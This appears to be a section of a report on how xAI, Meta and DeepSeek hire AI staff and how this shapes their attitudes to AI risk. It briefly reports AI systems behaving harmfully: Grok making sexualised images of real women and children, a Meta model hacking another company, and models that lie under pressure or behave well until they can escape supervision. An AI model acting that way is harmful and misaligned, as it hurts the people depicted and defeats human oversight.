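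The best evidence for loyalty as a hiring criterion comes from Bloomberg's 2026 reporting on SpaceX. CzechCrunch's *Chcete pracovat pro Elona Muska?*, a Czech summary of that reporting, describes reverence for Musk and his vision as SpaceX's first unwritten criterion for judging newcomers. It says former employees found it increasingly hard to separate commitment to the company from commitment to Musk, and one described the atmosphere as sometimes close to cult-like. CzechCrunch cautions that this does not make SpaceX a cult or mean that everyone there thinks this way.

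Newmoney goes further and says that employees owe Musk unquestioning devotion. But it relies on Bloomberg too, so the two articles are not independent. La República's *¿Quiere trabajar en SpaceX?* (2026), which also credits Bloomberg, leads instead with SpaceX's preference for experience over degrees.

Bloomberg's reporting covers SpaceX, a company of about 22,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with training AI models. The vision is mainly about settling Mars, and an engineer could share it fully whether they thought AI was harmless or likely to kill everyone. xAI had hired its founders and much of its staff before it became part of SpaceX. The reporting makes it more likely that xAI's recruiters now look for devotion to Musk, but it doesn't show that they do.

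The evidence is stronger that Musk's companies punish public dissent. In 2022 SpaceX dismissed employees (eight, according to CzechCrunch) who had written an open letter criticising Musk's behaviour on social media. Newmoney reports that a senior executive then told staff that SpaceX was Elon and Elon was SpaceX. Benjamin De Kraker said in February 2025 that xAI had told him to delete a post or be fired. The post ranked AI models by coding ability and placed Grok 3, then unreleased, below some of OpenAI's. He resigned rather than delete it. A lab that reacts this way to a coding ranking would presumably also discourage staff from calling its products dangerous.

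People may also stay for money. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026, which made many long-serving employees rich. Fortune (2026) describes a welder who received shares worth $10,000 when SpaceX hired him full time. He sold some in 2020, and the rest were worth over $1.1 million. As at Anthropic, such gains make it hard to tell devotion from financial interest.

Musk more likely chose xAI's founders for their research records than for loyalty to him, since all eleven left within about three years. The claim that xAI hires for loyalty is therefore mostly an inference from what happened at Twitter and SpaceX. The evidence for extreme effort is much stronger, because Musk has demanded it in writing and people who worked at xAI have described it.

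### Safety at xAI

The most damaging evidence about safety at xAI concerns Grok's images. From late December 2025, X users found that Grok would alter photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, and in mid-January said it would stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that it would refuse illegal requests. xAI sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" to many press enquiries.

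CNN reported that three people from xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal. They gave no reasons. In February a former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety" at the company. The Verge also reported claims by former staff that Musk was trying to make Grok more "unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship.

These accounts come from a few anonymous former employees, who may have had grievances. But the image scandal makes the accounts more credible, since other leading labs had already blocked most requests of that kind. The accounts are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because a company could allow offensive images as a matter of free expression and still take care that its models don't help anyone make a biological weapon.

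xAI did have formal commitments on such dangers. In the risk management framework it published in August 2025, it undertook to release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It also required models to lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. xAI used this test as a rough guide to the danger of losing control of a model. Numerical limits like these are easier to check than general promises. Still, a limit of one half is very lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass.

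xAI published this framework about three months after its own deadline, and a month after releasing Grok 4 with no account of its safety testing. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called that release reckless, though he was speaking about a competitor. xAI also had an outside adviser in Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Observer reported that he was staying on after Ba resigned. "Zero safety" is therefore an exaggeration if it means that nobody at xAI had ever worked on the subject. It could still be a fair description of how much influence those people had over products.

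Musk replied to the criticism in February by saying that safety was everyone's job at xAI, not the work of a separate department. He pointed to Tesla and SpaceX as companies that build safe products this way. If safety is everyone's job, xAI would depend more on its ordinary engineers' judgement about risk than Anthropic does, since Anthropic has a large safety staff. But there is no sign that xAI asks engineers about risk before hiring them.

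### Musk's own view of the risk

Musk has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity, and he has offered a theory of how xAI could reduce it. Introducing the company in 2023, he argued that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would try to preserve humanity, because people make the universe more interesting. Many alignment researchers would find this inadequate, because developers may fail to give an AI that goal, and an AI that finds people interesting could keep them in conditions they would hate.

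Musk's explanation for taking part in the race resembles Anthropic's. He has said he was reluctant to build AI but concluded he couldn't stop it, and would rather participate than watch. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he said he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Someone that fatalistic can believe in a high chance of disaster without seeing much reason to slow down.

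In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must pace the development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Musk also agreed, posting "Dario is right", but his post did not commit xAI to anything.

Musk's commercial interests make the post hard to interpret. xAI was behind its rivals, and a slower race would have given it time to catch up. But SpaceX was earning billions by renting chips to Anthropic, and a slowdown could have reduced that income. He had also been warning about AI for about a decade before he had either interest, which is a reason to think he meant it.

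So an xAI employee who believes that AI could destroy humanity agrees with Musk. Talking about the danger in general shouldn't threaten anyone's job, but proposing to delay Grok because of it might. Newcomers could learn from Musk to believe both that AI is very dangerous and that xAI should build it quickly. Coxon described a similar combination of views at Anthropic, but at xAI it would come from the leader's example rather than from the hiring filter.

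### The case for Musk's approach

Experienced AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and several labs richer or more successful than xAI are competing for them. Entrepreneur cites an estimate by Second Talent, a recruitment platform, of 1.6 million open AI jobs in 2026 and 518,000 qualified candidates. A recruitment firm has an interest in making the shortage look severe, but even a much smaller shortage would justify looking beyond experienced AI researchers. A strong physicist can learn machine learning, and a short list of achievements lets people without famous employers or degrees compete on what they have done.

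The approach has also succeeded outside AI. The Next Web credits Musk's speed and tolerance for risk with extraordinary results in hardware, and xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis was one of the largest in the world within about two years of the company's founding. The Next Web doubts that the style suits research, where the best people have many other offers and little patience for instability. Every co-founder has left, which supports that view. xAI had fallen behind its rivals by March 2026, but this is not evidence against hiring outsiders, because Musk called for them two months later and the people who built the early models were mostly established researchers. By December his new recruits had been there for half a year at most, too short a time to judge them.

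Musk's engineering method is harder to defend when the danger is catastrophic. He tells staff to question every requirement and remove any part or step that seems unnecessary. Newmoney notes that SpaceX engineers have sometimes removed parts that turned out to be needed. This can be a sensible way to learn with an uncrewed test rocket, because the company can lose it, put the part back and try again. It worked less well with Grok's images, because xAI could add restrictions later but could not undo the harm to the people in the photographs. If a model escaped human control, there might be no chance to put the safeguard back.

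Because xAI selects for loyalty, its caution probably depends almost entirely on Musk's judgement at the time. Anthropic selects people who say they would accept a costly halt for the sake of safety. Employees devoted to Musk might accept one because he ordered it, even if they had never thought about AI risk. That could make caution easier for a founder who takes the danger seriously, since he would not have to persuade his engineers first. But the same employees would probably also keep going if he told them to. During the image scandal, Musk had the authority to switch the feature off at once, but xAI restricted it only after governments had begun to complain.

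## Meta: recruiting established researchers with very large pay

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, rebuilt its AI staff by pursuing specific people at rival labs. Meta had released Llama 4 in the spring of 2025 to a lukewarm reception, and he wanted researchers who had already helped build better models. Unlike Musk, who a year later asked strangers to prove their ability in three bullet points, Zuckerberg already knew what his candidates had done, so his difficulty was persuading them to leave.

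### The 2025 recruiting drive

Zuckerberg reportedly worked from a "literal list" of researchers and engineers (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). He contacted people on it himself, hosted some of them, and made offers that surprised their employers.

Meta made its biggest purchase in June 2025, when it paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. The deal brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer, although he is not a computer scientist. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) warned that Meta's many scientists might not like this. Zuckerberg told staff that he considered Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation", so he evidently judged his leaders by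 something other than research.

He also hired Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Daniel Gross, the former chief executive of Safe Superintelligence. Meta agreed to buy the venture capital firm the two had founded. On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division containing the company's existing AI teams and a new lab for its next models. His memo named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

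### What "$100 million" meant

Sam Altman made Meta's offers famous in mid-June, when he told a podcast that the company had tempted many OpenAI staff with "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more in yearly pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was "being dishonest". *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that some of the new recruits also disputed the claim. Bosworth said that Meta was paying a premium for a small number of leadership roles. The technology writer Siegler quotes a fuller version of Bosworth's remarks, in which he added that the $100 million was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things".

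Most other reporting fits Bosworth's version better. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Zuckerberg had offered some people packages of $100 million. Wired reported, without naming a source, that $100 million was the total first-year pay in some longer deals, and that the largest were worth $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, which summarises these reports, adds that a Meta spokesman called the $300 million figure false. Zuckerberg said many of the published numbers were inaccurate, but acknowledged "an absolute premium" for the best people.

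The figure was therefore most likely total pay for a few senior recruits, possibly for their first year alone. Even so, $100 million is about 250 times the median annual pay of Meta's research scientists, which Lutz puts at around $400,000.

Neither executive was neutral. Siegler suggests that someone might publicise such a number to make Meta employees on ordinary pay resentful. Bosworth was talking to those employees, so he had a reason to play the number down.

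The timing of the pay affects what kind of person it attracts, because a signing bonus rewards people for joining while shares that vest over several years reward them for staying. Accounts of Meta's terms conflict. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, citing Bloomberg, describes stock grants that usually depend on performance and may take more than four years to vest. Lutz says the grants often vest immediately. Meta may have agreed different terms with different people.

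### Who came and who refused

By July 2025 Meta had hired at least 16 scientists and engineers from rivals, ten of them from OpenAI. The OpenAI hires included Trapit Bansal, who had helped start the company's work on reinforcement learning, a training method useful for building models that reason. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai had set up OpenAI's Zurich office only in late 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (2025). Meta hired four more in a single day: Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Hongyu Ren and Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT. Gurman and Wagner's *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (2025) reports that Yu had led OpenAI's perception team. From Google, Meta hired Jack Rae, a technical lead on pretraining, and at least two others. Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's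 work on foundation models, reportedly received a package worth more than $200 million.

Seven of the 11 people in the first announced group earned their undergraduate degrees in China, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, before continuing their studies in the United States. *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites their LinkedIn profiles for these details. A Chinese lab might have hoped to hire people like these as returnees.

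Much less is public about who refused Meta's offers. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, reportedly turned down about $1 billion for her startup, Thinking Machines Lab. Altman claimed that Meta "had to go quite far down their list" before anyone at OpenAI accepted. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) argues that those hires seem to contradict Altman, but the five came from a different company, so they are weak evidence of whom Meta could recruit from OpenAI. Google DeepMind enforces non-compete clauses of six to twelve months on full salary, which could have kept some of its researchers from leaving, whatever they thought of Meta.

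If the people who turned Meta down worried more about AI than those who accepted, Meta would have selected less worried researchers without intending to. Testing this would require Zuckerberg's list and the views of everyone on it.

### Cuts, departures and more hiring

The hiring spree was short. In August 2025 Meta paused recruitment across the new division, except for roles critical to the business, while it planned the next year's headcount. It also split the division into four groups, including TBD Lab, which built large language models under Wang, and FAIR, Meta's long-established group for fundamental research. *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025), which draws on reporting by The Verge, names Rohan Varma and Chaya Nayak among the people who had already left the wider organisation. In 2026 Axios reported that several of Meta's prized recruits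 had quickly left, some for OpenAI.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 roles from FAIR and its AI infrastructure teams. The same month, it hired Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, for a reported $1.5 billion over six years. If that figure is right, his package averaged $250 million a year, slightly more than 600 Meta research scientists would earn in total at median pay. Not everyone who lost a job was a research scientist, but the comparison gives some idea of how unevenly Meta valued its staff.

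Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang. He called Wang "young and inexperienced" and predicted that many more people would leave.

Meta kept recruiting from Thinking Machines. Joshua Gross, who had built the startup's main product, joined in March 2026, and by April five of its founding members were at Meta. Gross had worked at Facebook from 2018 to 2022 and then at OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reports that Meta also hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helps people create AI agents, in March and agreed to repay Dreamer's investors. In May, Meta began laying off 8,000 people elsewhere in the company, partly to pay for AI.

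Luke Metz, another Thinking Machines co-founder, had returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that he was at Meta by August. Tulloch's departure became public two weeks later. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched Muse, its new family of models and AI assistant, and that his reasons were unclear. If his reported package vested evenly, he would have earned about $230 million in 11 months and given up nearly $1.3 billion.

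Some of the leaders Zuckerberg hired in 2025 have stayed longer. Gross, the former head of Safe Superintelligence, was still helping to run Meta's computing strategy in November 2026. That month Santosh Janardhan, who had been Meta's head of infrastructure since long before the hiring drive, told staff that he would leave early in 2027. News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026) reproduces his memo, in which he gives no reason connected with AI risk.

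### What the filter selects for

Meta looked first for people who had already built leading models. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told The Washington Post that such work takes strong software engineering, a good deal of mathematics and years of practice with very large computing systems. Few people outside the leading labs can get that practice. By contrast, about half of Anthropic's technical staff had no experience in machine learning when they joined. None of the accounts of Zuckerberg's approaches to researchers mention a question about AI risk.

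Hiring people for their technical record could make a lab's staff either more or less worried about risk. In Field's survey, people who worried more were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning but knew more about safety concepts. Someone who has spent three years at OpenAI has probably heard of most of those concepts, though Coxon's complaint about the company suggests that people can hear of them without taking them seriously.

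Meta's second filter was willingness to change employers. Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai left OpenAI after about half a year in Zurich. Metz worked at OpenAI, Thinking Machines, OpenAI again and then Meta. People who have changed employers easily before are more likely to accept the next offer too, which may be one reason Meta has had trouble keeping some of its recruits. Several of the first 11 had worked or interned at Meta before, so they presumably knew the company.

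Meta often hired people who already worked together. Amy Anton, a recruiter for a venture capital firm, told The Washington Post that one famous researcher can attract others. When a whole team moves, its members bring views they formed at a company with its own hiring filter. Meta could get staff from OpenAI who worry about risk or staff from an agent startup who are relaxed about it, and its own interviews might have little effect on which it gets.

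### Missionaries and mercenaries

Altman told OpenAI's staff in the summer of 2025 that missionaries would beat mercenaries. He was mainly predicting which company would do better, but the comparison also has a moral side. If Meta's recruits came for the money, they might not care much what the technology does to the world.

The quick departures give the prediction some support, since they suggest that Meta's pay did not win people's loyalty. Tulloch fits the prediction less well, because someone interested only in money would be unlikely to give up most of a $1.5 billion package unless he had a better offer or the terms were less generous than reported.

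The moral charge is much weaker. The people Altman called mercenaries had worked for him a few weeks earlier, and their opinions about extinction are unlikely to have changed when they accepted Meta's offer. Altman's terms would class Metz as a missionary during two periods and a mercenary during at least one. OpenAI also paid its staff highly. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a report that OpenAI's stock-based pay had grown more than fivefold in a year to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue. OpenAI then reviewed its pay again in response to Meta.

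The size of an offer also depends more on the employer's finances than on the employee's motives. Meta made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024, so a researcher who raised that by 0.17 per cent would cover a $100 million offer in a year. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told The Washington Post that somebody who raised profit by a tenth would be underpaid at $100 million. Zuckerberg was also offering more computing power per researcher than other labs. A researcher who worries about AI might want the computing power for safety experiments, or might plan to give most of the money away.

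Still, anyone who accepted was at least willing to work at Meta, and some worried researchers might refuse to do that. Very large pay could weaken this self-selection. As an invented example, suppose a rival lab has 100 researchers, 40 of whom worry about catastrophe. If Meta makes them all ordinary offers, and 5% of the worried and 20% of the others accept, it hires two worried people and 12 others, so 14% of its recruits are worried. If it instead offers very large pay, and 40% of the worried and 60% of the others accept, it hires 16 worried people and 36 others, and the worried share rises to 31%. This result depends on money overcoming people's reservations. If all but two of the worried researchers would refuse at any price, Meta would hire those two and the 36 others, and the worried share would be about 5%.

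So the pay could have made Meta's new staff either more or less worried about risk than ordinary offers would have. The direction depends on how firm the objections to Meta were at the labs it recruited from, which the size of the packages doesn't show.

### LeCun and the older research group

Before 2025, LeCun was the best-known voice on AI risk at Meta. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks, and had spent years publicly dismissing the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. He argued that large language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, so the systems people feared were not close. He also argued that intelligence doesn't make a machine want to dominate anyone, and that engineers could build safeguards into the goals of future systems as they developed them.

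His critics reply that a system might seek power as a means to other goals, which is known as instrumental convergence. They also doubt that engineers can specify the safeguards correctly before a system becomes dangerous. His argument about timing would be much weaker if language models turned out to be enough, or if another approach arrived sooner than he expected.

FAIR's researchers did not necessarily agree with LeCun, their most famous colleague, but his position made scepticism respectable there. A newcomer who worried about extinction would have known that the chief scientist thought the worry was silly. Wang's arrival reduced LeCun's authority before LeCun left. Their quarrel was about who should direct research. "You don't tell a researcher what to do," LeCun told the Financial Times, and he did not attribute his departure to a disagreement about danger.

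His departure could have changed the average opinion at Meta without changing anyone's mind. He raised $1 billion to start AMI Labs in Paris, and drew its founding team almost entirely from Meta's AI researchers. If the people who followed him tended to share his views, Meta lost some of its firmest sceptics just as it was bringing in staff from OpenAI, and the remaining staff would be more worried about risk on average. The 600 job cuts might have had the same effect, since some of them were at FAIR, but no survey recorded what the people who lost their jobs believed.

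### Did the recruits bring safety ideas?

The best documentary evidence is a change in Meta's safety policy. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers three kinds of catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Meta says the section on loss of control is an addition to its original Frontier AI Framework. The company used the new version for Muse Spark, the reorganised division's first model, released in April 2026. LeCun had left by then and the recruits from OpenAI had been there for most of a year, so the timing fits the idea that new staff brought new concerns.

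But xAI had included loss of control in its own framework in August 2025, though there is no sign that it screens its staff for concern about risk. A company can add a section on loss of control because competitors have one, or because lawyers or governments expect it. Meta's framework doesn't identify who asked for the change.

Meta's test reports provide somewhat better evidence, because they show that people inside the company work on these dangers. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the model's remaining risk acceptable in all three areas. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) classified the updated model as "high risk" before safeguards, except for loss of control, which it rated "moderate or lower". Meta concluded that its safeguards reduced the overall risk to "moderate or lower" and released the model. All of these were Meta's judgements of its own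 product. The July report came from security staff and a team that works on preparedness, adversarial testing and alignment. Meta therefore had the kind of specialists that safety-branded labs employ, but they could be a very small share of its AI staff.

Former Anthropic employees are unlikely to explain much. Seven of the first 11 recruits had worked at OpenAI and the rest included people from Google, so only a few could have come from Anthropic. Gross had run a lab marketed as focused on safety, and the investment firm he shared with Friedman had backed that lab. But he went to Meta to work on products and later on computing capacity, and neither job gives him an obvious role in deciding how much safety testing a model needs.

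Meta also tried to hire safety expertise directly. In June 2026 it recruited the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a startup that sold security tools for AI systems and had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and a US government standards body. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) names the founders as Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. Like Zhao, Song has signed a public statement about the risks of AI. Li and Song were to report to Friedman, and Koyejo to the head of FAIR, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*.

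Four months later Meta let the whole group go. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, reports that the company blamed clashing working styles and insisted that it was still focused on safety, alignment and "frontier risk". That explanation is vague, comes only from Meta, and doesn't establish that Meta found the group too cautious. Virtue's main business was finding weaknesses in companies' AI systems and blocking harmful behaviour while they ran, which a firm with billions of users would want even if nobody there feared extinction. But the group had little time in four months to change its colleagues' views, and the July report appeared only two weeks after news of its hiring.

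The recruits probably made safety ideas more familiar at Meta, but they are unlikely to have made the company resemble Anthropic. OpenAI had selected them first, and Meta then selected them for technical achievement. Neither selection process resembled Anthropic's interview about its mission.

### Zuckerberg on slowing down

Zuckerberg's account of AI risk differs from the one common at Anthropic. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, August 2026) calls balance of power "the foundation of safety". He thinks the main danger is that a few companies or governments could monopolise superintelligence, and he proposes giving everyone access to it. Chan and Ortutay (2026) note in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that he published the essay days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

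Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that he was redefining safety as a question of who holds power, when the more urgent question is whether anyone can control the systems. Wide access could help against a company that tries to dominate others, but it would not help stop a model from escaping its developers, and it would give more people the chance to misuse one.

On 15 September Zuckerberg responded to Amodei's call for the industry to pace its progress. He argued that labs need not wait for an agreement, because each lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it safely can. He wrote that people won't want agents that fail to do what they ask, and that a lab whose models cause harm faces serious legal liability. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces his post in full.

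The first incentive works for failures that customers can see, such as an agent that books the wrong flight. It works less well for a model that behaves perfectly in ordinary use and badly only when it has a chance to escape supervision, because customers would have no reason to avoid it until it was too late. Liability is also limited. No court could make Meta pay more than it had, and it was worth about $1.7 trillion in November. After human extinction, nobody could sue at all. A company facing a small chance of a disaster that would do far more damage than it could pay for would therefore have too little financial reason to prevent it.

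Zuckerberg also recommended independent evaluators, whom he said Meta already used "in several areas". Amodei's proposal would give outsiders extensive access to a lab's most advanced systems, while Zuckerberg's wording would let each lab choose which areas to open. He said Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. This commitment is a real restriction if Meta keeps to it, but the rest of such a large company's computing power could still support a great deal of research on self-improvement.

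He gave Muse as an example of a lab acting alone, saying that Meta had delayed it "for several months to focus on safety and security". *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) quotes him as saying that Meta had not asked other labs to do the same. Muse Spark had been available since April, so he presumably meant the wider family of models and the assistant that Meta launched in September. Albergotti describes those models as open source. Meta can't recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it, so care before release matters more.

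The delay of several months is better evidence of caution than the essay, because it gave competitors more time. Poor performance may also have contributed. The Next Web reported in April that Avocado, another model Meta was developing, was falling short of Google's Gemini on some internal tests, though it is unclear whether Avocado became part of the delayed release. Zuckerberg called the delay part of Meta's "day-to-day work". Some of the researchers he recruited in 2025 were probably involved in the delay, but he did not say who had asked for more time or what problem they had found.

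## DeepSeek: hiring young graduates trained in China

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, mostly hired recent graduates of Chinese universities, and some people who were still studying at one. He wanted almost the opposite of what Zuckerberg looked for in a recruit.

Liang could be patient with young hires because he already had money. In 2015 he started High-Flyer, a fund that trades using mathematical models, and in 2021 it invested in a supercomputer with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. High-Flyer financed DeepSeek until 2026, so for three years Liang had no outside investors who might have pressed him for quick results.

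### Why Liang preferred beginners

Liang explained his approach in two interviews with Waves, a Chinese business publication. In the 2023 interview, he was asked about the possibility that many of the people he needed might work only at labs like OpenAI's and Facebook's. According to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), Liang answered that experience helps with short-term goals, but that basic ability, creativity and love of the work matter more in the long term. He thought China had plenty of candidates with those qualities. He argued that experienced people will say without thinking how something should be done, while people without experience have to try repeatedly and so find a solution that fits the current situation.

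This argument applies better to research than to routine work. An engineer who has run a large computing cluster for ten years has ready answers that are mostly right, and a beginner who rediscovers them wastes time and computing power. But when nobody knows the answer, a newcomer may try an idea that an experienced researcher might rule out because it failed before.

DeepSeek's best example is multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs while it runs. Liang said in 2024 that a young researcher thought of it after studying how others had modified the standard design. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. Yu reports that the technique needs 5–13% of the memory of the usual method. One AI researcher told Yu that most companies would have dropped such an idea at the planning stage for lack of confidence.

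A single success can't show that beginners are better at research. Liang didn't say how many of his young researchers' ideas had failed, and experienced people at other companies have also invented plenty. Some of his confidence came from High-Flyer, where the core team, including him, started with no experience of quantitative trading. Other firms presumably hired beginners and failed, but journalists rarely interview the founders of failed firms.

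Liang wanted passion as well as ability. He told Yu that passionate people often seek the company out, so DeepSeek depends on both attracting the right applicants and choosing among them. He also said the company makes sure recruits share its values, and relies on managers' example rather than a written statement to keep people in agreement.

So DeepSeek does seem to screen for a mission, but a different one from Anthropic's. The introduction to an English translation of Yu's 2024 interview points out that DeepSeek describes its mission as unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity, and doesn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that could match people at most intellectual work.)

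A filter like this favours people who think AGI is possible and want to build it. Liang said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but would arrive within our lifetimes. DeepSeek's staff may therefore be less sceptical of explosive progress than the Chinese researchers whom Field and colleagues heard about. LeCun is unworried about catastrophe because he thinks human-level AI is far off. If DeepSeek's staff are also unworried, they probably have a different reason or haven't thought much about the danger.

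### How DeepSeek chooses people

Liang said in 2023 that new graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of the core technical jobs. Some accounts describe a formal limit on candidates' years of experience, but he said High-Flyer did not deliberately avoid experienced people. In 2024 he described the team behind the V2 model as new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. He said none of them had come back from overseas. He admitted that the world's 50 best researchers might not be in China, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train such people itself.

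Jiang reports in *China's AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of 'young geniuses'* that DeepSeek credited two young researchers, Gao Huazuo and Zeng Wangding, with key innovations in multi-head latent attention. Gao won a first prize in a national physics competition at school and then studied physics at Peking University, according to Wenxuecity (2025). Luo Fuli, who became the best known of DeepSeek's young researchers, had worked at Alibaba's research academy before she joined High-Flyer in 2022. So even in the early years, Liang's team included people with some industry experience.

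TMTPost's *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？* cites recent graduates who went through more than six rounds of interviews at DeepSeek, compared with about four at large Chinese technology companies. Candidates write code on the spot, design systems and reproduce results from papers. Interviewers also question them about their own papers in increasing detail until they run out of answers, to check that they really did the work. This suits a company that hires people straight from university, because a student paper may be all a candidate has to show.

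None of these accounts mentions DeepSeek asking applicants about the dangers of AI, so its recruits' views on those dangers probably depend more on who applies than on how the company chooses among them.

In July 2026 Li Bojie, a candidate, publicly complained about DeepSeek's hiring process. Li had attended a programme for gifted teenagers at the University of Science and Technology of China, and later joined the first intake of Huawei's "genius youth" scheme. Vonng, in *The Bojie Li–DeepSeek Interview Controversy*, quotes Li's complaint that DeepSeek made him wait half a month after he passed a written test. It then asked him to write code in both of the first two rounds, though no other company had asked for any coding round. TMTPost reports that an interviewer suspected him of copying code, and that Li took offence and ended the interview.

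Li's account alone isn't enough to judge whether the suspicion was fair. The dispute shows that even a candidate with an impressive record had to prove he could write code, which fits Liang's preference for ability over experience. But Li complained about delays, tests and an accusation, so the dispute isn't evidence that DeepSeek rejects people for being too experienced.

Recruits join an unusually flat organisation. *DeepSeek无人创业* (Feng, 2026) describes a research team with only two levels, Liang and the researchers, and no formal performance targets or overtime. Liang said in 2024 that anyone with an idea could use chips from the training cluster without approval and bring in any interested colleague.

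This freedom could help a researcher who worried about safety, because they could in principle start an experiment without justifying their use of chips, which staff at xAI must do. Liang was describing a much smaller company, though, and he added that DeepSeek's leaders commit resources once an idea looks promising, so a large safety project would probably need his support. TMTPost compares him to Musk because he leads both the technical work and the business, and warns that nobody could correct him if his technical judgement were wrong.

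Young recruits may also be more likely than experienced hires to learn their view of risk from Liang. Someone who joins DeepSeek from a doctoral programme may never have worked at another lab, whereas a researcher whom Meta hired from OpenAI arrived with opinions formed there. The DeepSeek recruit also sees Liang reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions every day. If DeepSeek's researchers hold similar views on risk, they could have acquired them after joining.

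### What the Hoover and Stanford studies found

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) tested the popular story that DeepSeek's researchers are young and home-grown. With the Hoover Institution and Stanford's institute for AI, they listed everyone named on DeepSeek's first five papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. They used the institutions listed on each person's publications to reconstruct where that person had studied and worked. The Hoover Institution (2026) update added DeepSeek's papers on its V3.2 and V4 models.

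| | Five papers (2025) | Seven papers (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Careers only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Core authors, named on every paper | 31 | 31 |
| Core authors with careers only in China | 14 of 28 with known affiliations | 10 of 31 |

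Liang's description fits a small majority of the authors. It fits the core authors less well, because only about a third of them had careers entirely in China. The 80 authors with US ties were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them now work in China. DeepSeek evidently benefited from people with foreign experience, even if Liang didn't go abroad to recruit them.

These results seem to contradict Liang's claim that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas, since every core author is listed on the V2 paper. But 31 of the 49 authors with US ties in the first study had spent only one year in the country. Liang might not have counted a doctoral student who visited an American university for a year and then graduated in China.

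Some of the foreign experience may also have been credited to the wrong people. OpenAlex matches publications to authors, and many Chinese names are identical in Latin letters. Zegart and Johnston show Liang moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although Yu describes his background as entirely Chinese. Zegart and Johnston also list Wang Bingxuan among the researchers who stayed in America, but Feng reports that he left DeepSeek for Tencent. The supposed current employers of other DeepSeek authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the American arm of Otsuka, a drug company.

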